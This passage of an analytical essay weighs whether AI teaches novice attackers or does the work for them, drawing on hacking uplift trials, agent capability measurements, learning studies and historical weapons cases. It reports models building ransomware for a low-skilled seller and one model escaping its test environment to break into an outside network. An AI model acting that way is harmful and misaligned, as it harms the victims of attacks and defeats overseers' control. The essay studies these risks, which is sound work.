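If 30% of the internet group could complete a stage, such a trial, with 125 people in each of the four groups, could reliably detect a rise to about 45%. At the first trial's cost per person, 500 participants would cost about $6 million, but the total would probably be lower because much of the expense is fixed. Participants would need more than four hours of practice with AI, so that poor use of the model did not hide its value. Researchers should also record every attempt to estimate a rate of learning.

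If people with expert instructions still failed about as often as those with only the internet, the sceptics would be right that practical skill is the main barrier, and better instructions from future models would change little. If the instructions alone greatly raised the success rate, a lack of good advice had been holding novices back, and they should do better as models make fewer mistakes. If people with both the instructions and AI did much better than those with the instructions alone, the extra help would have to come from diagnosing problems as they arose. Klempner believes AI can do this for a beginner, but no trial has yet isolated the effect.

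## Does AI teach attackers or do the work for them? The hacking trials

In a hacking trial that ended in January 2026, almost all novices with AI failed the harder tasks. A few months later, an AI agent completed the same tasks with very little human help. The learning-curve argument should fit hacking better than laboratory biology, because hacking takes no manual skill beyond typing, and a failed attempt often produces an error message within seconds, which a beginner can paste into a chatbot. If poor manual skill and unnoticed failures held back the novices in the biology trial, novices with AI should do much better at hacking.

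### RAND's trial with 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use some of the best chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half could not use AI. Some participants were novices and others were "technical", a group that included people with some background in cybersecurity.

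The tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, a common training format in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. RAND arranged them in three chains, each representing a complete attack. Participants had eight hours to work on them.

RAND found that AI generally did not raise completion rates by a statistically significant amount for novices or technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so there were few successes to compare. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues think this may be an example of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most, but they call the evidence limited.

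Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the participants were novices, which would put about 39 in each group, and that 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain. By the formula used for the biology trial, AI would have had to raise that rate by about 27 percentage points for the hacking trial to detect the effect reliably. A real gain of 18 points could easily look like chance. The 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would be even weaker evidence, because with groups of this size a difference at least that large would appear roughly 40% of the time even if AI helped both equally. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain.

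Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. The gain for novices was not statistically significant, but it would be valuable if real and lasting. On the invented learning curve with a b of 0.32, a person working alone becomes 1.4 times as fast by about the third attempt and 2.2 times as fast by about the twelfth. But RAND timed people while they had the AI, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from their own skill.

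### "Onboarding" and "execution"

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the chatbot gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on every task in the chain.

The difference matters because an attack needs every stage to work. In a hypothetical five-stage attack, a novice with a 60% chance of success at each stage finishes about 8% of the time. If AI raises that chance to 90% on only the first two stages, the novice finishes about 17% of the time, compared with 59% if it does so on all five. RAND therefore recommends that researchers focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little more help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

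Onboarding is the trial's best sign that people learned something, because a novice who has picked up the basics should be able to use them later in the chain. But the chatbot may have answered the opening questions for them, since those are often the easiest, and too few novices may have reached the later questions for AI to make a visible difference there.

The effect on motivation fits Klempner's idea that AI keeps people from giving up. It could matter even if the chatbot taught very little, since someone who keeps trying has more chances to succeed. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

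Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. The novices in the biology trial had freer access to the models. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more than RAND's participants.

### The same challenges with an agent

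After the trial, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour and that the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the people supervising the agent did little except get it going again when a process froze.

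| | Trial with people | Re-test with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots of 2025 | Claude Code with models from early 2026 |
| Who carried out the steps | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |

The models were newer, and they no longer depended on a novice to carry out their advice. A novice using a chatbot has to try each suggestion, notice what happened, decide which part of the output matters and describe it in the next question, and can go wrong at any of these steps. An agent runs the command, reads the result and tries something else itself, so the novice has no chance to make these mistakes.

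RAND changed both the model and the way people used it, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Giving a new group of novices the 2026 models as ordinary chatbots would help separate the two effects. Better models probably account for much of the difference, because AISI was already testing models as agents in 2025 and has seen them improve very quickly since.

The re-test measured substitution. It included no learners, and typing a simple prompt teaches a person almost nothing about breaking into a computer. In the first study, participants did the work themselves, so they could at least have learned from the chatbot.

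RAND's researchers ran the agent, so the re-test didn't directly show what novices can do with one. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could solve the challenges, which is reasonable given how simple the prompts were. They accept that some people without technical experience may find installation daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help with that.

The times and costs are slightly less certain because at least one of the agent's attempts had a head start. A model found progress that a different model had already made on the same target and built on it, which saved time and money. RAND regards this "piggy-back" attack as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after a break-in.

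Sperisen and colleagues compare the agent's user with the "script kiddie" Schneier describes. Previously, such a person could not exploit even a publicly known weakness until a skilled programmer had written the code to do it. Claude Code can write and run that code on request. RAND concludes that novices probably can now, or very soon will be able to, exploit many systems whose owners have not installed the available fixes.

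This conclusion is narrower than the study's title suggests, and it is convincing for unpatched systems. It may not hold for well-defended ones, because nobody was watching RAND's targets for intruders and an agent could make any number of clumsy attempts. A real security team might notice those attempts and shut the attacker out. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attack. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

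### How quickly agents are improving

The 4.7-month doubling time mentioned earlier, from February 2026, is the UK AI Security Institute's latest published figure for hacking tasks. The institute measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it.

The institute timed experts on more than a third of its hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculated the length of task at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. Every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it is

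H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

where H(0) is the length at the start. With d at 4.7, growing from 16 minutes to eight hours, a thirtyfold increase, takes about 23 months. But by May 2026, less than nine months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so the comparison exaggerates the speed-up somewhat. The institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the two models that had beaten its trend, marked the start of a faster one.

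The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed from the calculation. Other estimates are similar. METR's results imply 4.2 months for software tasks in general, and the safety research firm Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all of these estimates use the same basic method and could share its faults. The institute's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, so its task set can no longer measure the full ability of the best models.

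The institute has therefore built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. This answers one objection to capture-the-flag challenges, that they are designed to be solvable. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

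Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. This supports Schneier's point that agents can get past errors that would stop an ordinary tool.

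The test still had no security team on watch. AISI had also switched off the safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to do the same to a real company.

Open-weight models, which let attackers avoid a company's safeguards, are also cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of a long attempt at The Last Ones, an easier simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. The cheaper models didn't get as far. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled.

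Open-weight models have improved since that test. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a model whose weights became public in November 2026 matched a closed model from June on three new and better-protected networks. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

### Do agents help beginners or experts more?

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes NeuroGrid, a three-day capture-the-flag competition with 36 challenges, run by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box in November 2025. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. This seemed to contradict the expectation that the user's skill should matter less and less if agents do nearly all the work.

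The best teams gained more in speed than in solve rate. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that elite teams with AI were three to four times as fast. In solve rate, teams with AI had an advantage of 3.2 times overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Perhaps the strongest human teams could already solve most of the challenges, so AI mainly helped them work faster.

Hack The Box let teams choose whether to use AI rather than assigning it at random, so the teams that used it may have been more skilled or more serious about winning. At a 2026 event run by the company, 68% of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*. The agents may have helped those teams reach the top 25, or the best teams may have been the first to adopt them.

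Looking only at the top 5% of teams can also make AI's advantage look smaller than it was. If AI lifts an average team into that group, that team is compared with human-only teams that got there by skill.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells training and would benefit from a finding that skill still matters. In its report on the contest, the company argues that the benefits depend on how well people direct agents and check their output. In its press release, it warned of a "talent pipeline risk" and stressed the need for workers who are fluent in AI. The company could be right that skill still matters, but the contest can't establish this.

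In RAND's best estimates, by contrast, novices gained more than technical participants. Neither result is strong, and both could be true. RAND saw the difference on its easiest chain, with chatbots that explained the basics. Hack The Box's teams used agents on challenges at four difficulty levels, where an experienced person could notice when the agent was going wrong. By April 2026 such supervision mattered less, at least on challenges as hard as RAND's, because the agent solved them without expert advice.

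### Attackers with little skill

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes the clearest real case of a low-skilled attacker. A person in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or fixed the main components without Claude. If so, Claude did the work for the seller rather than teaching them to do it. The customers needed even less skill because they bought a finished product.

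Anthropic could read the conversations, so its report is unusually direct evidence of what the AI did. It is weaker evidence of what the seller could have done alone, because a competent programmer may also ask an AI to do everything.

Amazon's security team described a much larger campaign in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker or small group with limited technical ability used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network) in over 55 countries. The campaign took about five weeks and relied on basic failings such as weak passwords. When a target was better protected, the attackers usually moved on to an easier one. AI seems to have let them attack far more targets without making them capable of a difficult attack.

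This fits the assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency predicts that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

The best-known AI intrusions are weaker evidence about novices. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and suspected Chinese operations against several government organisations in August 2026. Government-backed spies are not beginners. In another listed incident, from July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment and broke into an outside company's network without a human attacker. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, has an interest in presenting the threat as urgent.

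In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya urges businesses to reconsider the assumption that unsophisticated attackers pose little risk. The advice is sensible, but a few cases can't show how common such attackers are. AI companies see only their own users, not people who run open-weight models privately. It is also unclear how much these attackers could have done with ready-made tools.

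### Separating learning from substitution

RAND could separate the two effects by randomly assigning new novices to three groups, one without AI, one with a chatbot and one with an agent running on the same model. A week later, everyone would attempt new challenges of similar difficulty without AI. If chatbots teach people to hack, the chatbot group should do better than the group that never had AI. The agent group might do worst, because its members would have spent the first session watching while the others practised.

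A dozen people in each group would be plenty for the first session if almost nobody finishes without AI and almost everybody finishes with an agent. Measuring what people learned would require far more people. If 20% of the group without AI and 35% of the chatbot group solved the later challenges, a trial would need about 107 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, by the same formula as before.

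Some of the challenges should also have a security team defending them. An agent may be able to break into a passive target no matter who is using the agent, but once defenders respond, a user who understands what the agent is doing might be able to redirect it. If trained people did much better than novices with the same agents on these challenges, that would show that skill still matters for attacks on well-defended targets.

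Evidence about real attackers will have to come from investigations. RAND recommends a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to actual attacks. Investigators could make it more useful by recording what each attacker could do before using AI and which steps the AI carried out. If some attackers began with AI and later managed similar attacks without it, that would be the first good evidence outside an experiment that AI had taught them.

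## Do people keep the skills they practise with AI?

None of the biology or hacking trials took the AI away afterwards to see what people could still do. Several studies in schools, universities and workplaces have. If AI makes people competent sooner, as the learning-curve argument claims, people who practised with AI should later do better without it than people who practised alone for the same time.

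### Tutors in mathematics and physics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising school mathematics. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Another used a version that drew on teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes.

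During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks out of 100, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

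Pupils who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than pupils who practised without AI. People often cite the tutor as the good news in this experiment because it avoided the harm, but this result is less encouraging for the learning-curve argument. Judging by the practice sessions alone, both AI groups seemed to be learning much faster. The pupils themselves were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

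An AI tutor at Harvard did better. The physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller taught 194 students one lesson in class and another at home with the AI tutor, and half the students did the two in the opposite order. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary results in which students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The gain from the AI lesson was about double the gain from the class, which implies a starting score of about 2.8. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how people and machines think, reports that students also needed less time with the AI tutor.

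The Center for Engaged Learning praises the trial for trying to isolate the medium of teaching, but the trial only partly succeeded, because students with the AI also worked at home and at their own pace. The AI tutor relied heavily on teachers' work, too. KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. A person planning a crime could ask a chatbot for hints in the same way, but no expert would have checked them. The test covered two lessons and did not measure what students remembered months later.

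### Ordinary chatbots

Contractor and Reyes found a lasting benefit without a specially built tutor. Their 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. On an unaided five-question test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, from a base of 56.3%. That is a gain of about a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If the rest gained nothing, those who used it gained about 10 points on average on the first test.

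This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can speed up learning, but the tests covered facts and concepts, which are information more than know-how. Contractor and Reyes also found that students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The AI did some of the drafting, and the students used the time this saved to study what the test would cover.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI does the practice for people. They gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some volunteers had an AI assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, while those who had worked alone solved 74%.

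That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI helped some weak participants reach three. The exclusions removed six of the 191 people with AI but 43 of the 163 without it. A second experiment, with 667 people, used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to six percentage points, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the group without it.

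In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while people who had worked without AI skipped 7%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The volunteers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. The volunteers also earned nothing extra for correct answers, whereas an attacker has a strong reason to keep going.

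### Programmers learning a new library

Programming is closer to the skills that worry people. In an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. They had 35 minutes, and half of them had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

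In Anthropic's summary, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, which was not a significant difference. But all 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned. The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used the chatbot.

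| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
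| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and better programmers may have asked better questions, but the bottom row is still a problem for the learning-curve argument. Klempner expects AI to help beginners by telling them why an attempt failed, yet the people who relied on it most for that were the slowest and learned the least. A chatbot can fix one fault without making the user better at finding the next. Most of those who used AI effectively did only about as well as the people without it.

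Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because the user no longer has to work out what to ask.

### Newcomers in customer support

The best evidence that these skills last comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company that was gradually introducing an AI system. During live chats, the system suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. On average, workers with the system solved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers solved 30% more, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

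Workers with two months' experience and the AI did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no AI. The second group had more than three times as much experience, but learning curves flatten, so the extra months may be worth only a modest gain in performance. On the invented curve with a b of 0.32, somebody with three times as much practice is about 1.4 times as fast. The newcomers were also using the AI at the time, so the comparison mixes what they had learned with what the AI was doing for them.

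Software outages helped to show whether workers had learned from the AI or only did better while using it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI unexpectedly stopped working, workers still did better than they had before the company introduced it. The gain was largest among those who had used the AI most and followed its suggestions most closely. This is what one would expect if the suggestions had taught them, but it isn't proof, because keen workers may both follow advice and learn quickly.

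Support workers have unusually good conditions for learning. They handle one chat after another, see suggested replies, decide whether to use them and find out from the customer whether they worked. The system was also trained on examples of the company's own chats, and it sometimes gave no suggestion on topics with too few examples. Someone building a weapon gets far fewer attempts, and there are few good examples to train a model on.

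### One student learning to hack

Learning in schools and offices is very different from learning to commit crime, but one long study looks at hacking. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed an undergraduate for almost a year as she learned to hack with an AI agent. She had never tried a hacking competition, though she had about six years' experience of operating computer systems.

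With the agent, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition and failed the fifth after ten hours. Schachner and Wachter compared her times with those reported by 29 people who had tried at least some of the same challenges. She was faster than their average on two challenges and slower on two. On one of the slower ones, the agent could not operate a standard tool properly, so she did part of the work by hand. That challenge took her seven hours, compared with an average of less than two.

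Afterwards the student reported that she could do beginner-level tasks alone. Nobody tested this, and she was one of the paper's two authors. There is also no way to know what she would have learned from a year of practice without AI. It is also unclear whether novices in RAND's much larger trial retained anything they learned from the early "onboarding" help that chatbots seemed to give them.

A study of one student can show that a result is possible for someone with her background, but it gives very little evidence of how common that result is. Even if only one in 20 similar students could do as well, the study would have had a 5% chance of picking one of them. Schachner and Wachter accept that her technical experience may explain how quickly she adapted to the tool, and that people without that experience might do worse.

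### When the skill lasts

Most of these results are consistent with each other if keeping a skill depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. Contractor and Reyes' students handed over some drafting but were tested on what they had read. The Turkish pupils handed over problem-solving, the same skill their exam tested. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes the extreme case in medical education, known as "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI from the start and never develop the skill.

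People may be able to avoid this without doing all the work themselves. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners used AI to write programs and then modified code by hand. A week later, without the AI, they did at least as well as beginners who had never had it. Participants who already knew some programming seemed to benefit more. Contractor and Reyes also found larger gains among students with better grades, which supports the view that AI helps people with some training before it helps complete beginners.

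Observational evidence points the same way but is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. AI may not be the cause, because people who are losing interest may both rely on it and stop improving. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also warns that the experiments so far do not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

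People will not necessarily learn faster with each new model, even if it scores higher on tests than the last. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Ordinary coursework may not need the newer model, so the result could be different for a harder subject.

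Very little of this research involves manual skill. The main exception is *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of four studies in which 268 people practised simulated surgery. Experts rated those with AI tutors slightly higher than those with human teachers, by 0.20 points (margin of error 0.01 to 0.39), but the reviewers had low confidence in this result. It is some evidence against the view that hands-on skill requires a human teacher. However, a simulator can measure a trainee's performance directly, while a chatbot depends on what a novice thinks to tell it.

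### Does an attacker need to keep the skill?

Someone planning a single attack might not need to retain the skill, since they can keep using AI until the end. An exam without AI therefore tests something they may never have to do. The programmers who learned least in Anthropic's experiment still finished their tasks. For such an attacker, the practice scores in Turkey would matter more than the exam results.

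That holds only while the AI is right and available. Suppose that in the ten-step project from earlier, a dependent user completes a step only when the AI's advice is right, while a skilled user also catches half of the AI's mistakes. The figures are invented.

| Chance that the AI is right at each step | Dependent user finishes | Skilled user finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% |
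| 99% | 90% | 95% |

Skill triples the chance of success with the least reliable model but makes little difference with the most reliable one. Dependence on AI is therefore a serious handicap today in subjects where models often make mistakes, but it will matter less as models improve. The programmers' weak results on finding errors suggest that people who practise with AI may not develop the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

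An attacker who depends on AI is also easier to stop than one who has learned the skill, because a company can close the attacker's account. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who had asked the AI for answers skipped more problems once it was gone, so some people may give up sooner than if they had never used it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids losing access but can still get bad advice.

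Criminals who attack repeatedly have more reason and more opportunity to learn than people preparing a single attack with a weapon. A hacker can try hundreds of targets and see within minutes what worked, much like the customer-support workers. Such hackers are therefore more likely to develop lasting skill, provided they do some of the work themselves instead of leaving it all to an AI agent.

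## How AI compares with manuals, the internet and ready-made tools

People worried that technology was spreading dangerous skills long before chatbots. Dynamite alarmed governments in the 1880s, as did a bomb-making book in the 1970s, and by the 1990s people were worried about the internet. These older cases can show whether attacks became more common or more deadly once the technology had spread, which trials of AI can't. For each case, it helps to ask who gained access, what they could then do, and what happened to attacks afterwards.

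### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

In *Power to the People* (2019), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin traces how violent groups have taken up new technologies since the nineteenth century. In a later article, *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), she distinguishes "closed" technologies from "open" ones. Governments keep closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, rare, expensive and secret. Anyone can buy an open technology, tinker with it and find uses its inventor never intended, often without understanding how it works.

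Dynamite was an open technology. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 as a safer and more powerful explosive for industry, and in Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Buyers could get a high explosive without knowing any chemistry. Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and anarchists later carried out hundreds of bombings around the world. One bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed at least 30 people and wounded more than 300.

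Cronin catalogued 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, Hammes's (2020) review of her book. This fits the idea that supply drove the attacks, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a circle of that radius covers more ground than England and Wales, and the factories probably stood near mines, railways and cities, where political conflict was also more common.

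Regulation provides a better test. Hammes writes that it reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while the United States failed to regulate and the bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. If that is right, both supply and motive mattered. The counts are rough, though. Hammes gives 216 American bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year, but the *New York Times* reported in 1908 that Chicago alone had one a month. The smaller figure must leave out many bombs planted for other reasons.

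The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948, and for years the government did not share it even with allies. Later it let other countries build factories, and copies spread around the world. The rifle is light, reliable and simple, so small rebel groups could match government troops at close range. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a scholarly discussion of Cronin's book, reports that rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin accepts that the rifle was only one cause of the increase. Colonial empires were also collapsing in those decades.

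Deborah Avant, one of the scholars in that discussion, asked why Cronin had picked these two weapons. Cronin answered that she wanted to explain why they had such a large effect on political violence when other technologies, some of them better, did not. Studying two weapons that led to waves of attacks is a sensible way to find out what helps a weapon spread, but it can't show how often a new technology leads to such a wave.

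The weapons that spread were cheap, simple to use, and easy to obtain, carry and hide. Cronin also found that insurgents have rarely used the most advanced technology of their time and have usually adapted something already common. On this account, a cheap AI model that everybody has is more worrying than the newest one, which makes it more important that open-weight models lag only a short time behind the newest models.

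### *The Anarchist Cookbook* and the 1997 report

A manual gives its reader instructions, but no weapon or materials. The best-known example is *The Anarchist Cookbook* (1971). According to Breinholt's *Books as Contraband* (2018), William Powell, a 19-year-old anti-war activist, compiled it from information anyone could have found at the New York Public Library. The book therefore saved its readers a search, much as a chatbot does when it combines scattered sources.

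Some criminals clearly used the book. In a Nevada case, a man testified that he and an accomplice had followed its instructions to build three devices before they posted another to a state trooper's home. More often, police only found a copy in a suspect's house. In a different case, prosecutors asked for a longer sentence because, they said, the defendant had gained a "special skill" in demolition by reading the book. They were treating information and know-how as the same thing.

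Such cases can't show how much the book increased crime. Court records include owners of the book who committed an offence, but not the many who did nothing or who tried its instructions and failed unnoticed.

The first official attempt to measure the effect followed the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours, somebody had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Congress asked the Attorney General for a study, and the US Department of Justice (1997) reported that such information was very easy to get. Its staff found at least 50 publications on the subject in the Library of Congress and the titles of more than 110 texts on a single website. Manuals for farmers and road builders also contained useful information.

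The department also found that, between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had obtained from the internet. That is about three cases a year, although few people were online for most of the period. These cases show that some bombers looked for instructions, but not that they needed them. The department conceded that in some cases it had no hard evidence that a suspect had used the instructions they had.

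Over roughly the same period, from 1984 to 1994, the number of bombings increased almost fourfold, according to an FBI survey. The FBI did not examine whether the spread of instructions contributed, and the US Department of Justice admitted that it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, was due to such material. The internet is unlikely to have caused most of the increase, since few American homes were connected before 1994. The *Cookbook* had already been on sale for more than a decade when the rise began.

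Bombings did not keep rising as the internet made bomb-making instructions easier to find. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives counted 251 in 2019 and 428 in 2020, compared with well over a thousand a year in the mid-1990s. Counting methods have changed, however, and better policing may have hidden some of the instructions' effect.

The fear that published information would let amateurs build nuclear weapons had even less support. The department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Roughly half came with sketches or phrases that the sender had taken from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had used such material to build a working device, though it had helped people write more convincing threats.

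Congress eventually passed a law, after attempts in three successive Congresses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it forbids people to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if they intend somebody to use the information for a violent federal crime, or if they know that a particular recipient plans to use it that way. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison.

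The law does not ban publishing manuals to the general public, because the American constitution protects free speech. An author who sells a manual to strangers usually doesn't know what any particular reader plans to do. The manuals stayed in circulation, so we can't use the trend in bombings after 1999 to judge whether removing information prevents attacks.

### What the internet taught

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, made the strongest case that online instructions would help terrorists less than they hoped. *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) uses two Greek words to distinguish technical knowledge that people can write down in explicit steps (techne) from practical skill that they develop by doing something repeatedly in a particular place (mētis). It argues that the internet spreads techne well but mētis badly.

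The argument rests largely on fieldwork. For *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney (2008) interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, among them police and intelligence officials, journalists, Muslim activists and current or former militants. He found that militants made basic mistakes even in their deadliest attacks.

Kenney's favourite comparison is between two British plots. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), his short article on the same research for the National Institute of Justice, points out that the men who tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors, and that their bombs failed. The London bombers of 2005 were petty criminals by comparison, but 56 people died in their attacks, including the bombers. Education clearly wasn't enough, but two of the 2005 group had trained in Pakistan, so the plots also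 differed in whether the plotters had teachers.

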